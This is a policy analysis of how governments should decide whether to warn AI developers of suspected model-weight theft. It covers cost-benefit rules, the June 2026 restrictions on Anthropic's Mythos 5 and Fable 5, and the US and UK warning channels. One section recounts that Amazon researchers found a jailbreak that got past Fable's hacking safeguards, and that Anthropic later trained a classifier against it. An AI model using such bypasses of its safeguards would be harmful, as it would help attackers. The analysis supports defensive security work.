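Like a tear line, this warning leaves out the details that only a few people at the laboratory could know. If that reduces *S* to $2 million, the threshold falls to 22%, and the warning passes if it averts as much loss as the full one. It would also pass if it averted less, as long as the amount was over $71 million, since 31% of $71 million is about $22 million. An agency that has decided against one warning should therefore check whether a less revealing one would pass.

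### Where the rule can go wrong

Even if the agency's estimates are accurate, 69 out of every 100 warnings it sends when it puts the probability of theft at 31% will concern thefts that never happened. Two in a row will be wrong almost half the time (0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48). If the security staff then take the third warning less seriously, and it would prevent only $50 million in losses from a real theft, its expected benefit is $15.5 million (0.31 × $50 million), which no longer justifies the same expense. The agency should count this reduction in the benefit of later warnings as a cost of the earlier ones.

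False alarms are also hard to learn from, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing was stolen. Giving the developer a probability helps, since a company told that theft was 30% likely has less reason to feel misled when it finds nothing. Asking for small precautions when the evidence is weak also helps, because staff are less likely to resent replacing some passwords than spending a month on a search.

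Nobody can estimate *L* with much precision. The agency can partly avoid the problem by working out how large *L* would have to be to justify a warning. At a probability of 31%, the full warning passes if it averts more than $113 million, so officials who disagree about whether *L* is $200 million or $2 billion would still agree to send it. But very large losses can make the rule useless. If *L* were $10 billion, the narrower warning would pass at a probability of 0.22%, and the agency would be sending warnings constantly. It also needs a minimum probability, or an estimate of how soon companies would stop reading the warnings.

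*S* is harder still, because it includes the risk to a person's life. An agency may reasonably refuse to weigh that risk against a company's money and set a limit instead. For example, it could withhold any warning that would let the rival narrow the possible informers to fewer than 20. It would then apply the rule only to the remaining warnings.

Some of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, for instance if the rival used the model to break into hospitals. Suppose the company would bear only $40 million of the $100 million. At 31%, responding is worth $12.4 million to the company and costs it $20 million, so it will probably do little, even though the total benefit of $31 million justifies the narrower warning. Besides sending the warning, the government would have to pay at least $7.6 million of the cost or require the company to act.

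### Warning early, waiting, or warning in steps

Some officials would warn the developer at once, even with low confidence, because a thief can return while analysts are still checking. Others would wait for corroboration to protect the source and the agency's credibility. The American duty to warn about threats to life is closer to the second position, since it applies only to "credible and specific" information.

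The case for waiting depends on whether better evidence will arrive in time. Suppose the developer has already given the agency its model's secret phrases, and testing the rival's model with them takes a month. As in the earlier calculation, the test detects 60% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. There is a one in five chance that a warning given after the month comes too late, so a full warning then averts $80 million on average instead of $100 million.

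A third approach is to send graded warnings, asking the developer to do more as the evidence improves. The agency might first ask the developer only to keep its old logs and replace its passwords and keys. Suppose this costs the developer $3 million, adds $2 million of risk to the source and averts $40 million of harm. If the test is positive, the agency sends the full warning. For comparison, suppose the warning about contractors' accounts averts $80 million of harm, which is more realistic than assuming it works as well as the full warning.

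| Policy | Expected net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Full warning now | −4.0 |
| Warning about contractors' accounts now | 2.8 |
| Full warning after a month, if the test is positive | 8.1 |
| Precautions now, then the full warning if the test is positive | 10.5 |

Waiting does better than sending the full warning now because the agency usually avoids exposing the source over a theft that never happened. Graded warnings do better still because the precautions are worth $7.4 million by themselves. This advantage doesn't depend much on the length of the delay. If the delay halved the harm the full warning could prevent, the value of waiting would fall to about $2.6 million, but the precautions would still be worth $7.4 million.

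The agency can use the same rule to set the grades of warning by weighing what each extra request or detail adds. The precautions are worth requesting at any probability of theft above 12.5%. Searching contractors' accounts would avert another $40 million in losses if the theft is real and costs another $17 million, so the agency should request it only above 42.5%. Naming the laboratory and explaining the evidence would avert a further $20 million but add $13 million of risk to the source, so this is worthwhile only above 65%. At 31%, the agency should therefore ask for precautions only. A positive test raises the probability to 96%, which justifies the full warning. A negative test lowers it to 15%, which is still high enough to leave the precautions in place.

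Waiting for corroboration is much less attractive when none is likely to come. If the rival uses the model only in secret, the agency can't test it, and a second human source may never appear. The best evidence is often in the developer's own logs, which the developer won't search without a reason. So an agency that insists on corroboration may never warn the developer.

Graded warnings can also fail, because a company may treat the lowest grade as a formality and do nothing. The precautions in this example are worth requesting only if they avert at least $16 million, so the agency should find out whether companies carry them out. It should also name the action it wants, because a security chief can't do much with a grade alone.

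### The Mythos and Fable restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models, perhaps partly because of a suspicion that it did not share with the company. The suspicion was about access to a running model. No official has publicly alleged that anyone stole the weights, and the government has published no evidence for the suspicion.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer and went only to approved organisations. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The next day the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any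 foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The official explanation was the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to deal with it and that Amodei had refused. A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, Politico, 2026). Lutnick's letter also mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic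 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), but it did not allege that they had.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the government's handling of it. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter also gave no specific details and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

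On 13 June, the news site Semafor published a different explanation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The article cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

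Other outlets soon made this claim look firmer than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) repeats it without a source and specifies Mythos 5, although Albergotti did not say which version of Mythos was involved. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (2026) attributes to Semafor the claim that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's article doesn't say so, and a group that could already use Mythos would have had little need to get past Fable's stronger safeguards. Neither article adds any evidence to what Albergotti's one source said.

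There is better evidence that officials were worried about Chinese access in general. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company that other reports named has denied any such ties. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. No public evidence connects the telecommunications company with the group that Albergotti's source described.

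The way the restrictions ended fits the jailbreak explanation better, though not perfectly. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier would not stop a group using Mythos through an approved organisation's account. But the government had first restored Mythos, on 26 June, only to a list of American organisations, citing its assessment of "diversion risks" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It therefore seems plausible that worry about Chinese access contributed to the decision, although there is very little public evidence that a China-linked group gained access.

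If the suspicion was real, the government probably had less disruptive ways to act on it. Some weeks earlier, it had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly did so. Anthropic needed only the customer's name. Closing the group's account would have ended its access, so officials who knew which account it was using could have made the same request in June. If they didn't know, they could have asked Anthropic to check the roughly 200 organisations on its successive lists, without explaining where the suspicion came from.

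The restrictions did far more harm. They took Fable away from all its users for more than two weeks, and much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported that one customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The officials' silence about the suspicion could also explain why the talks went badly. Amodei spent three calls arguing that the jailbreak was narrow. If some of the officials were worried about who was using Mythos, that argument could not have reassured them, and they may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic wasn't listening. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". However, the officials may have had good reasons for saying nothing, such as a source to protect or evidence too weak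 to mention. Albergotti's source may also have been wrong, and there may have been nothing to share.

Four members of Congress put some of these questions to Lutnick in an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what threshold of evidence the department had applied, when the government had first raised concerns with the developer, and whether the developer had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem. They also offered a classified discussion if necessary, so the government could have answered without publishing its intelligence.

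Anthropic argued afterwards that governments and developers had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak called for action. It has since published a draft five-level scale based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale rates how serious a jailbreak is, not how likely a claim is to be true, so it would have helped in the argument over Amazon's report but not with a suspicion about who was using Mythos. A scale for suspected theft would need to rate both how serious the theft would be and how likely it is that it happened.

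The draft's idea of measuring the help an attacker gets against the tools already available would carry over well to model theft. By that measure, the same discovery can be critical one year and trivial a few years later. A stolen model also does less harm as open models catch up with it, which weakens the case for risking a source to warn about that particular copy. The case for closing the thief's way in doesn't weaken in the same way, because the thief could use it again to take a newer model.

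## The channels from governments to AI developers

No American office has the specific job of telling AI companies that a rival may have stolen their weights, though several could do it alongside their other work. Britain has one obvious candidate for the job.

| Channel | Who handles it | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI security centre | NSA staff who work with companies | Foreign intelligence, partners' reports | Security guidance, private contact with partners | Military suppliers and government systems come first |
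| FBI victim notification | Agents in local field offices | Investigations, other agencies' reports | A call or visit to the victim | The messenger is also an investigator |
| CISA, the civilian cyber agency | CISA staff and member companies | Tips from companies, researchers and agencies | Alerts and joint planning | Little intelligence of its own |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department specialists | Models that developers submit for testing | Test results and advice | Not an intelligence agency |
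| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Staff of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ | Secret and commercial data | Automatic alerts, direct contact | Allies may forbid it to use their reports |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies' security teams | What members notice | Warnings to other members | No secret intelligence |

### The NSA's centre for AI security

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it could easily be the first to find technical evidence of a theft. General Paul Nakasone, its director at the time, announced an AI Security Center in September 2023. He said the center would help private companies understand threats to their intellectual property, according to The Washington Times (2024). It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, after President Trump's preferred name for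 AI, and is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA office that deals with companies.

*Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of the NSA unit, lists theft among the dangers the agency wants to protect AI systems from. The centre has three tasks: finding and countering weaknesses in AI, building partnerships with industry, and promoting good security practice. But its stated purpose is narrower, covering only AI in national security systems and in the defence industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the military. Some frontier developers supply the military and some have quarrelled with the Pentagon, so it isn't obvious that all of them would get the same attention.

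The centre's public work is general. In October 2026 it joined other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users didn't intend (NSA (2026)). The NSA could have published the same advice whether or not it suspected a theft. Anything more specific would go to companies privately, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

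### The FBI and CISA

The FBI has field offices nationwide, so it can send an agent to a company with a message from another agency. Federal law requires investigators to identify the victims of a crime and inform them of their rights at the earliest opportunity that won't interfere with an investigation. This still allows investigators to stay silent about stolen weights in many cases. A 31% chance that a theft occurred may not count as a detected crime, and counterintelligence agents who suspect an employee may prefer to watch that person before anyone at the company starts asking questions.

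In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general also found that the database the FBI uses to track its cyber warnings was incomplete and unreliable. A warning can also fail because the recipient doubts that it came from the FBI. The contractor who took the bureau's call to the Democratic National Committee in 2015 wasn't sure that the caller was really an agent. A developer can easily prevent that by giving its local FBI field office a named contact in advance and agreeing how each side will prove its identity.

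The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies and doesn't prosecute. In 2021 it launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which its staff work with technology and security companies to plan for attacks. CSET notes that the collaborative has already run exercises on AI incidents and suggests that it could share more intelligence with frontier developers.

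In 2023 CISA warned more than 1,200 organisations that a ransomware gang appeared to be in their networks, often before the gang had locked any files. Those warnings were easy to give because they usually came from technical tips, and a victim could check them within hours. A warning about stolen weights may put an informer in danger and take weeks to check, so CISA's record with ransomware is only modest evidence that it could handle such warnings well.

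CISA would also need another agency to supply the intelligence, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. CISA is not on the task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 to deal with AI's security risks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has also tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek. The October guidance names a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at the same institute, which is apparently CAISI under a new name.

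CAISI could help most with the analysis. Its staff know how frontier models behave and already talk to the companies that make them. They could also hold the secret phrases that developers train into their models, and run the tests for an intelligence agency.

The developer might hesitate to hand over the phrases because the Commerce Secretary used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. CAISI's testers, who work in the same department, didn't make that decision, but a company's lawyers will probably think about the department as a whole.

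### The British arrangement

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so the agency that intercepts the evidence can also warn the victim. The NCSC runs a free service called Early Warning, which automatically alerts organisations when internet addresses or domain names they have registered with the service appear in data about attacks. Some of that data is not available elsewhere.

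If GCHQ learned which address a thief had used, it could include the address in one of these routine alerts with little risk to its source. The service can't convey a claim that a foreign laboratory has the developer's weights, so someone would have to call the developer to pass that on.

The NCSC has also addressed American companies' fear that the government will pass on what they tell it. Under a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, the NCSC won't share information an organisation gives it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent.

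A weakness of the British arrangement is that GCHQ can decide whether a warning is worth the risk to a source without anyone outside the agency arguing for the company. The American system is slower, but the FBI can argue for a warning by pressing the CIA to release a report, and can appeal if the CIA refuses.

### What the April memo promised

On 23 April 2026, three months before accusing Moonshot, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about foreign companies distilling American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a plan to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences. The shared information would include "the tactics employed and actors involved", according to the text quoted by Lokmat Times.

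The government's promise to name the actors goes further than intelligence agencies usually do. It is easier to keep for distillation than for weight theft, because the developer can usually see the suspicious accounts already and needs to know only who is behind them. The government partly kept this promise in public when it named six Chinese companies in its September advisory.

The passages of the memo that set out these promises don't mention a duty to warn about stolen weights, but the memo could still be useful when analysts can't tell theft from distillation. In the invented case, the analysts think distillation is about twice as likely as theft. The agency could approach the developer about suspected distillation, which the memo plainly covers, and give the probability of theft in the same conversation.

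The memo is only a statement of policy, as The Next Web points out, so a company can't use it to demand anything. The day before it came out, a House committee approved a firmer measure, a bill that would require assessments of attacks that extract models' abilities and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). These provisions are mostly meant to punish the culprits, though a victim might also learn something new from an assessment.

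### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA, and AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and get the most urgent patches out first.

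The clearinghouse handles security flaws rather than thefts, but it could pass on part of a warning without mentioning a theft. Suppose an agency knew that a thief had entered through an unpatched flaw in a common router. The clearinghouse could mark the patch as urgent for everyone. The developer would fix the flaw, and the thief would see only another security update. But because the developer wouldn't know about the suspected theft, it would have no reason to search its logs or guard its next model better.

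The order also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence for new models.

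If the NSA had tested a model before its release, it would be more likely to recognise a stolen copy abroad and would have a better idea of how much damage the copy could do. Testing also creates a risk for the developer, because a thief might reach the model through the government testers, though the order calls for protections against hacking and disloyal insiders.

It isn't clear how far this has got. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was having many conversations with frontier companies. He didn't name the companies or say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

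### Section 4(c) and its deadline

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that calls for partnerships with "willing" companies. Its section 4(c) comes closest to setting up a channel for warnings about stolen weights. It gave the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form the partnerships, working through the NSA's AI centre. Besides threat intelligence, the text in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) lists other help that companies might receive:

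- joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to military suppliers.

Government help with vetting employees could be as useful to a company as threat intelligence. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but not whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, researchers want tighter limits on which employees can reach sensitive information. However, an agency that helps with vetting could damage an innocent person's career with a hint that the person never hears and can't answer.

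The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. If that works, agencies will probably find more signs of theft. The same paragraph requires a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, but it does not require one for sharing them with the companies whose models might be involved.

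Another part of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year at a time for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. This could matter to Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. An exception would let an agency keep working with such a company on threats, but the channel would be fragile because the exception would need renewing every year.

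The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, but it is not publicly known what the agencies did by then. They may have signed partnerships and kept them confidential, which would be normal for this kind of work, or they may have missed the deadline. Kosiba's remarks show that the NSA was talking to developers in August, but not that it had agreed to warn them about anything.

On 29 September, the White House meanwhile announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, connects the announcement with the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it. On 4 October, Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. This began another 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026),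 in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Developers could fairly ask the government to send them warnings too.

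### Companies that warn each other

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities. A suspected theft of weights would count as a threat, and members could share the suspected culprit, the method of attack and indicators of compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, which should stop them from exploiting a rival's problems for commercial gain.

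A developer that shares a warning with others could alert several companies quickly. If the developer in the invented case found a strange address in its contractors' traffic and shared it, five other companies could search for it that day. The developer would have to be careful with anything it had learned from the government, since the agency may have forbidden it to pass that on.

Members also have a reason to keep quiet, because none wants its competitors to know that its best model may have been stolen. The Forum reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but without details it is hard to judge whether members share embarrassing incidents or mainly attacks that everyone suffers. The Forum was still exploring how to share with governments when it published this account.

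Banks, power companies and other industries have larger bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. Members report attacks to a central staff, who can remove the victim's name and alert the rest. According to CSET, a bipartisan group of senators suggested that AI might need its own centre, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one. Such a centre would be suitable for sharing addresses and file signatures, but a report from a single human source shouldn't go to a long list of members, however carefully someone edits it.

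Developers are also building informal channels by hiring people from American intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a response to foreign spying. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Former officials can't lawfully pass on secrets without permission, but they know whom to call and understand that "unlikely" in an intelligence report may mean a 30% chance. Smaller developers that can't afford to hire such people are more likely to be left out of these channels.

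### The 2015 law on sharing

A warning often does little good unless the company can answer it. The agency may need to know whether an address appears in the developer's logs, and the developer's lawyers may worry about being sued for handing over data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was Congress's attempt to remove that worry. (People often shorten its name to CISA, which is also the agency's name.)

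The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing technical evidence of attacks, provided they follow its rules, such as removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts the shared information from public-records requests and lets competitors exchange it without breaking antitrust law. It required agencies to write procedures for sharing classified indicators with people who hold clearances and for declassifying others, but it didn't require them to share any particular report.

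Under the Act, a company generally has to send its information through the Department of Homeland Security's system to get full protection from lawsuits, so a developer that answered the NSA directly might be less well protected. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Weight theft by hacking is clearly covered, but a company accused of distillation could argue that it had only broken a contract. Using thousands of fake accounts to hide the activity probably goes beyond breaking a contract, though this could be disputed.

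The protection may soon expire. The law has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a temporary funding measure extended it only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to renew it for ten years in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

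If the law lapses again, agencies can still warn developers, but developers will be less likely to reply. A developer with a cautious legal department might search its logs after a warning and tell the agency nothing, so the analysts would never learn whether their 31% estimate was too high or too low.

### Proposals for a permanent centre

Hersman thinks these arrangements are too improvised. The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would be a permanent body in which government and company staff would share classified information in both directions. It would have secure rooms, classified computers and a small core of people with clearances. Other experts could receive one-time permission to see a particular secret. Companies would supply evidence of foreign targeting, suspicious behaviour and dangerous capabilities, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Government and industry would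 jointly govern the centre.

Hersman models the centre partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together reports from agencies that might otherwise each hold one piece. Evidence of stolen weights can be scattered in the same way. Weight theft would fit the centre's remit, but Hersman would start with the risk that someone uses AI to make biological weapons, so the first staff might know more about pathogens than about computer intrusions.

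CSET prefers to build on existing bodies by expanding the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and letting the Frontier Model Forum act as a point of contact for national security agencies. It also wants the NSA and CAISI to work out how to protect weights against states, which it expects could take years. RAND's 2024 report on model weights similarly concluded that developers would probably need the national security community's help to withstand the most capable states. Such help could make future thefts harder, but someone would still have to pass on any suspicion that a theft had already happened.

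Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum is one of those channels, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but duplication is a real problem because each extra office that handles a report could leak it.

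Some duplication is still worthwhile. Suppose each office has a 70% chance of getting a warning to the right person and a 2% chance of exposing a source worth $150 million. In the earlier example, a warning that prompted a $5 million search was worth $25 million on average. A second office raises the chance of delivery to 91%, so it adds about $5 million in expected benefit and about $3 million in expected losses from exposure. A third raises the chance only to about 97%, so it adds less than $2 million in expected benefit and nearly the same expected losses as the second. On these invented figures, the government should use only two offices, perhaps the NSA's centre and the FBI.

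A new centre would also have to overcome the companies' distrust. Hersman says trust is low after the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" handling of Mythos and Fable. A permanent staff whom developers knew personally might help, and so might the practice exercises Hersman recommends. Trust would probably grow faster if the government first sent companies some useful warnings and asked for nothing in return.

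The hardest objection is that officials could use what a company shares to punish it. A developer that receives a warning and searches its logs may find that it left a former contractor's account open for a year. That information would help the agency, but it might also interest a regulator. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force include the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). They have told AI companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

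Hersman would forbid the use of shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement and protect companies that act in good faith. Taken too far, this would let a negligent company shield itself from the consequences of its mistakes by reporting them first. The 2015 Act is narrower. It stops governments from using the indicators a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, but it doesn't stop a regulator from acting on evidence found elsewhere. A similar rule would suit stolen weights if the definition of indicators were widened to include the company's account of how the thief got in. Congress would have to enact the rule for more than a few months at a time, because the logs a developer hands over this year could still be in a government database when different people are in charge.

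## Which developers are warned, and whether that is fair

American law doesn't say which AI developers should hear about a suspected theft, so a company's chances of being warned depend largely on the ties it already has.

| What gets a company in | What it may hear | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Being an identified victim | A call or visit from the FBI | Any company, if the agency knows whose model it is and decides to warn |
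| A secret government contract and a cleared site | Classified briefings | Developers that do classified work |
| Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | Other members' warnings | Six large companies |
| A testing agreement | Informal contact with government specialists | Developers that submit their models |

The contract matters most for a detailed warning. A company can get a site clearance only if an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that involves secrets. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that starts the process when an agency first suspects a theft will be much too late.

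Companies with all these ties may gain less from them than outsiders suppose. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports interviewees' complaints that government information is sometimes too vague to act on. It also rates voluntary cooperation as the weakest of four ways to improve developers' security, partly because it reaches only firms that choose to deal with the government.

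### Who is left out

Start-ups are the most obvious group left out, but a small company may have something worth stealing, such as an efficient training method or another company's weights.

Developers that publish their weights need fewer warnings, since anyone can download the weights. But they keep their next model private until its release, and many never publish their training data or methods. Universities seldom train frontier models, though their researchers often work with companies that do. A vague warning to a university about foreign spies could cast suspicion on hundreds of innocent students. A list of internet addresses to search for would be safer and more useful.

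Companies in allied countries depend on their own governments for these warnings. An American agency would normally tell French intelligence about a threat to Mistral, a French AI developer, and let French officials decide what to pass on. If the intelligence was marked for release only to Britain, Mistral might hear nothing while a British company at the same risk got a warning.

Part of this is easy to fix. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single federal liaison for AI companies. If that office let any developer register a security contact, an agency would know whom to call at a start-up and could send an unclassified tear line without waiting for anyone to get a security clearance.

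### A developer in dispute with the government

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic had extensive ties to the government. Besides the clearance, it had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. That autumn the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

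On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on each. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under one law, finding that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked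 the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

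The designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy, but it doesn't stop an agency from telling Anthropic that someone has stolen its weights. The greater danger is that a company that loses its classified contracts may also lose the reason for its facility clearance. Without that clearance, it can receive only unclassified warnings. Neither the government nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the company still receives warnings.

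There is good evidence that the two sides kept talking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the designation. In June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Small Wars Journal (2026). An NSA official who wanted to warn the company that month could have spoken to one of them in person.

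Such contacts are fragile. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Trump said around the same time that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (PYMNTS, *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat*, 2026), but in September the defence undersecretary Emil Michael said it was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). A company's chance of hearing about a theft shouldn't depend on which of these conflicting statements an official follows.

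The lawsuits also give the government a reason to avoid contact with Anthropic. The California judge cited officials' talks with the company about Mythos as evidence that the officials didn't really fear sabotage. A government lawyer might conclude that every helpful warning weakens the case for the designation. That would be a poor reason to withhold warnings, because the government can warn a victim without trusting it much, just as the police will tell a suspect that someone has broken into his house.

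A more reasonable worry is that a company in a public quarrel might publicise a warning or use it in court. The Pentagon complained in its memorandum on Anthropic that the company had aired private negotiations in the press. But an agency can ask for a signed nondisclosure agreement, as it would from any other company, and leave out whatever would endanger a source. The appeals court's majority accepted a different fear, that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". Even if justified, that fear has little bearing on whether the company's security staff can keep a secret.

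### Section 3(b) and the "willing" companies

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 2026, could put other developers in a similar position. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes it as urging closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under section 3(b), a company that repeatedly acts against these policies could lose both its contracts and its subcontracts.

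The section allows agencies to make exceptions that last up to a year and can cover threat-intelligence sharing. The agency's head must personally report each exception in writing to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

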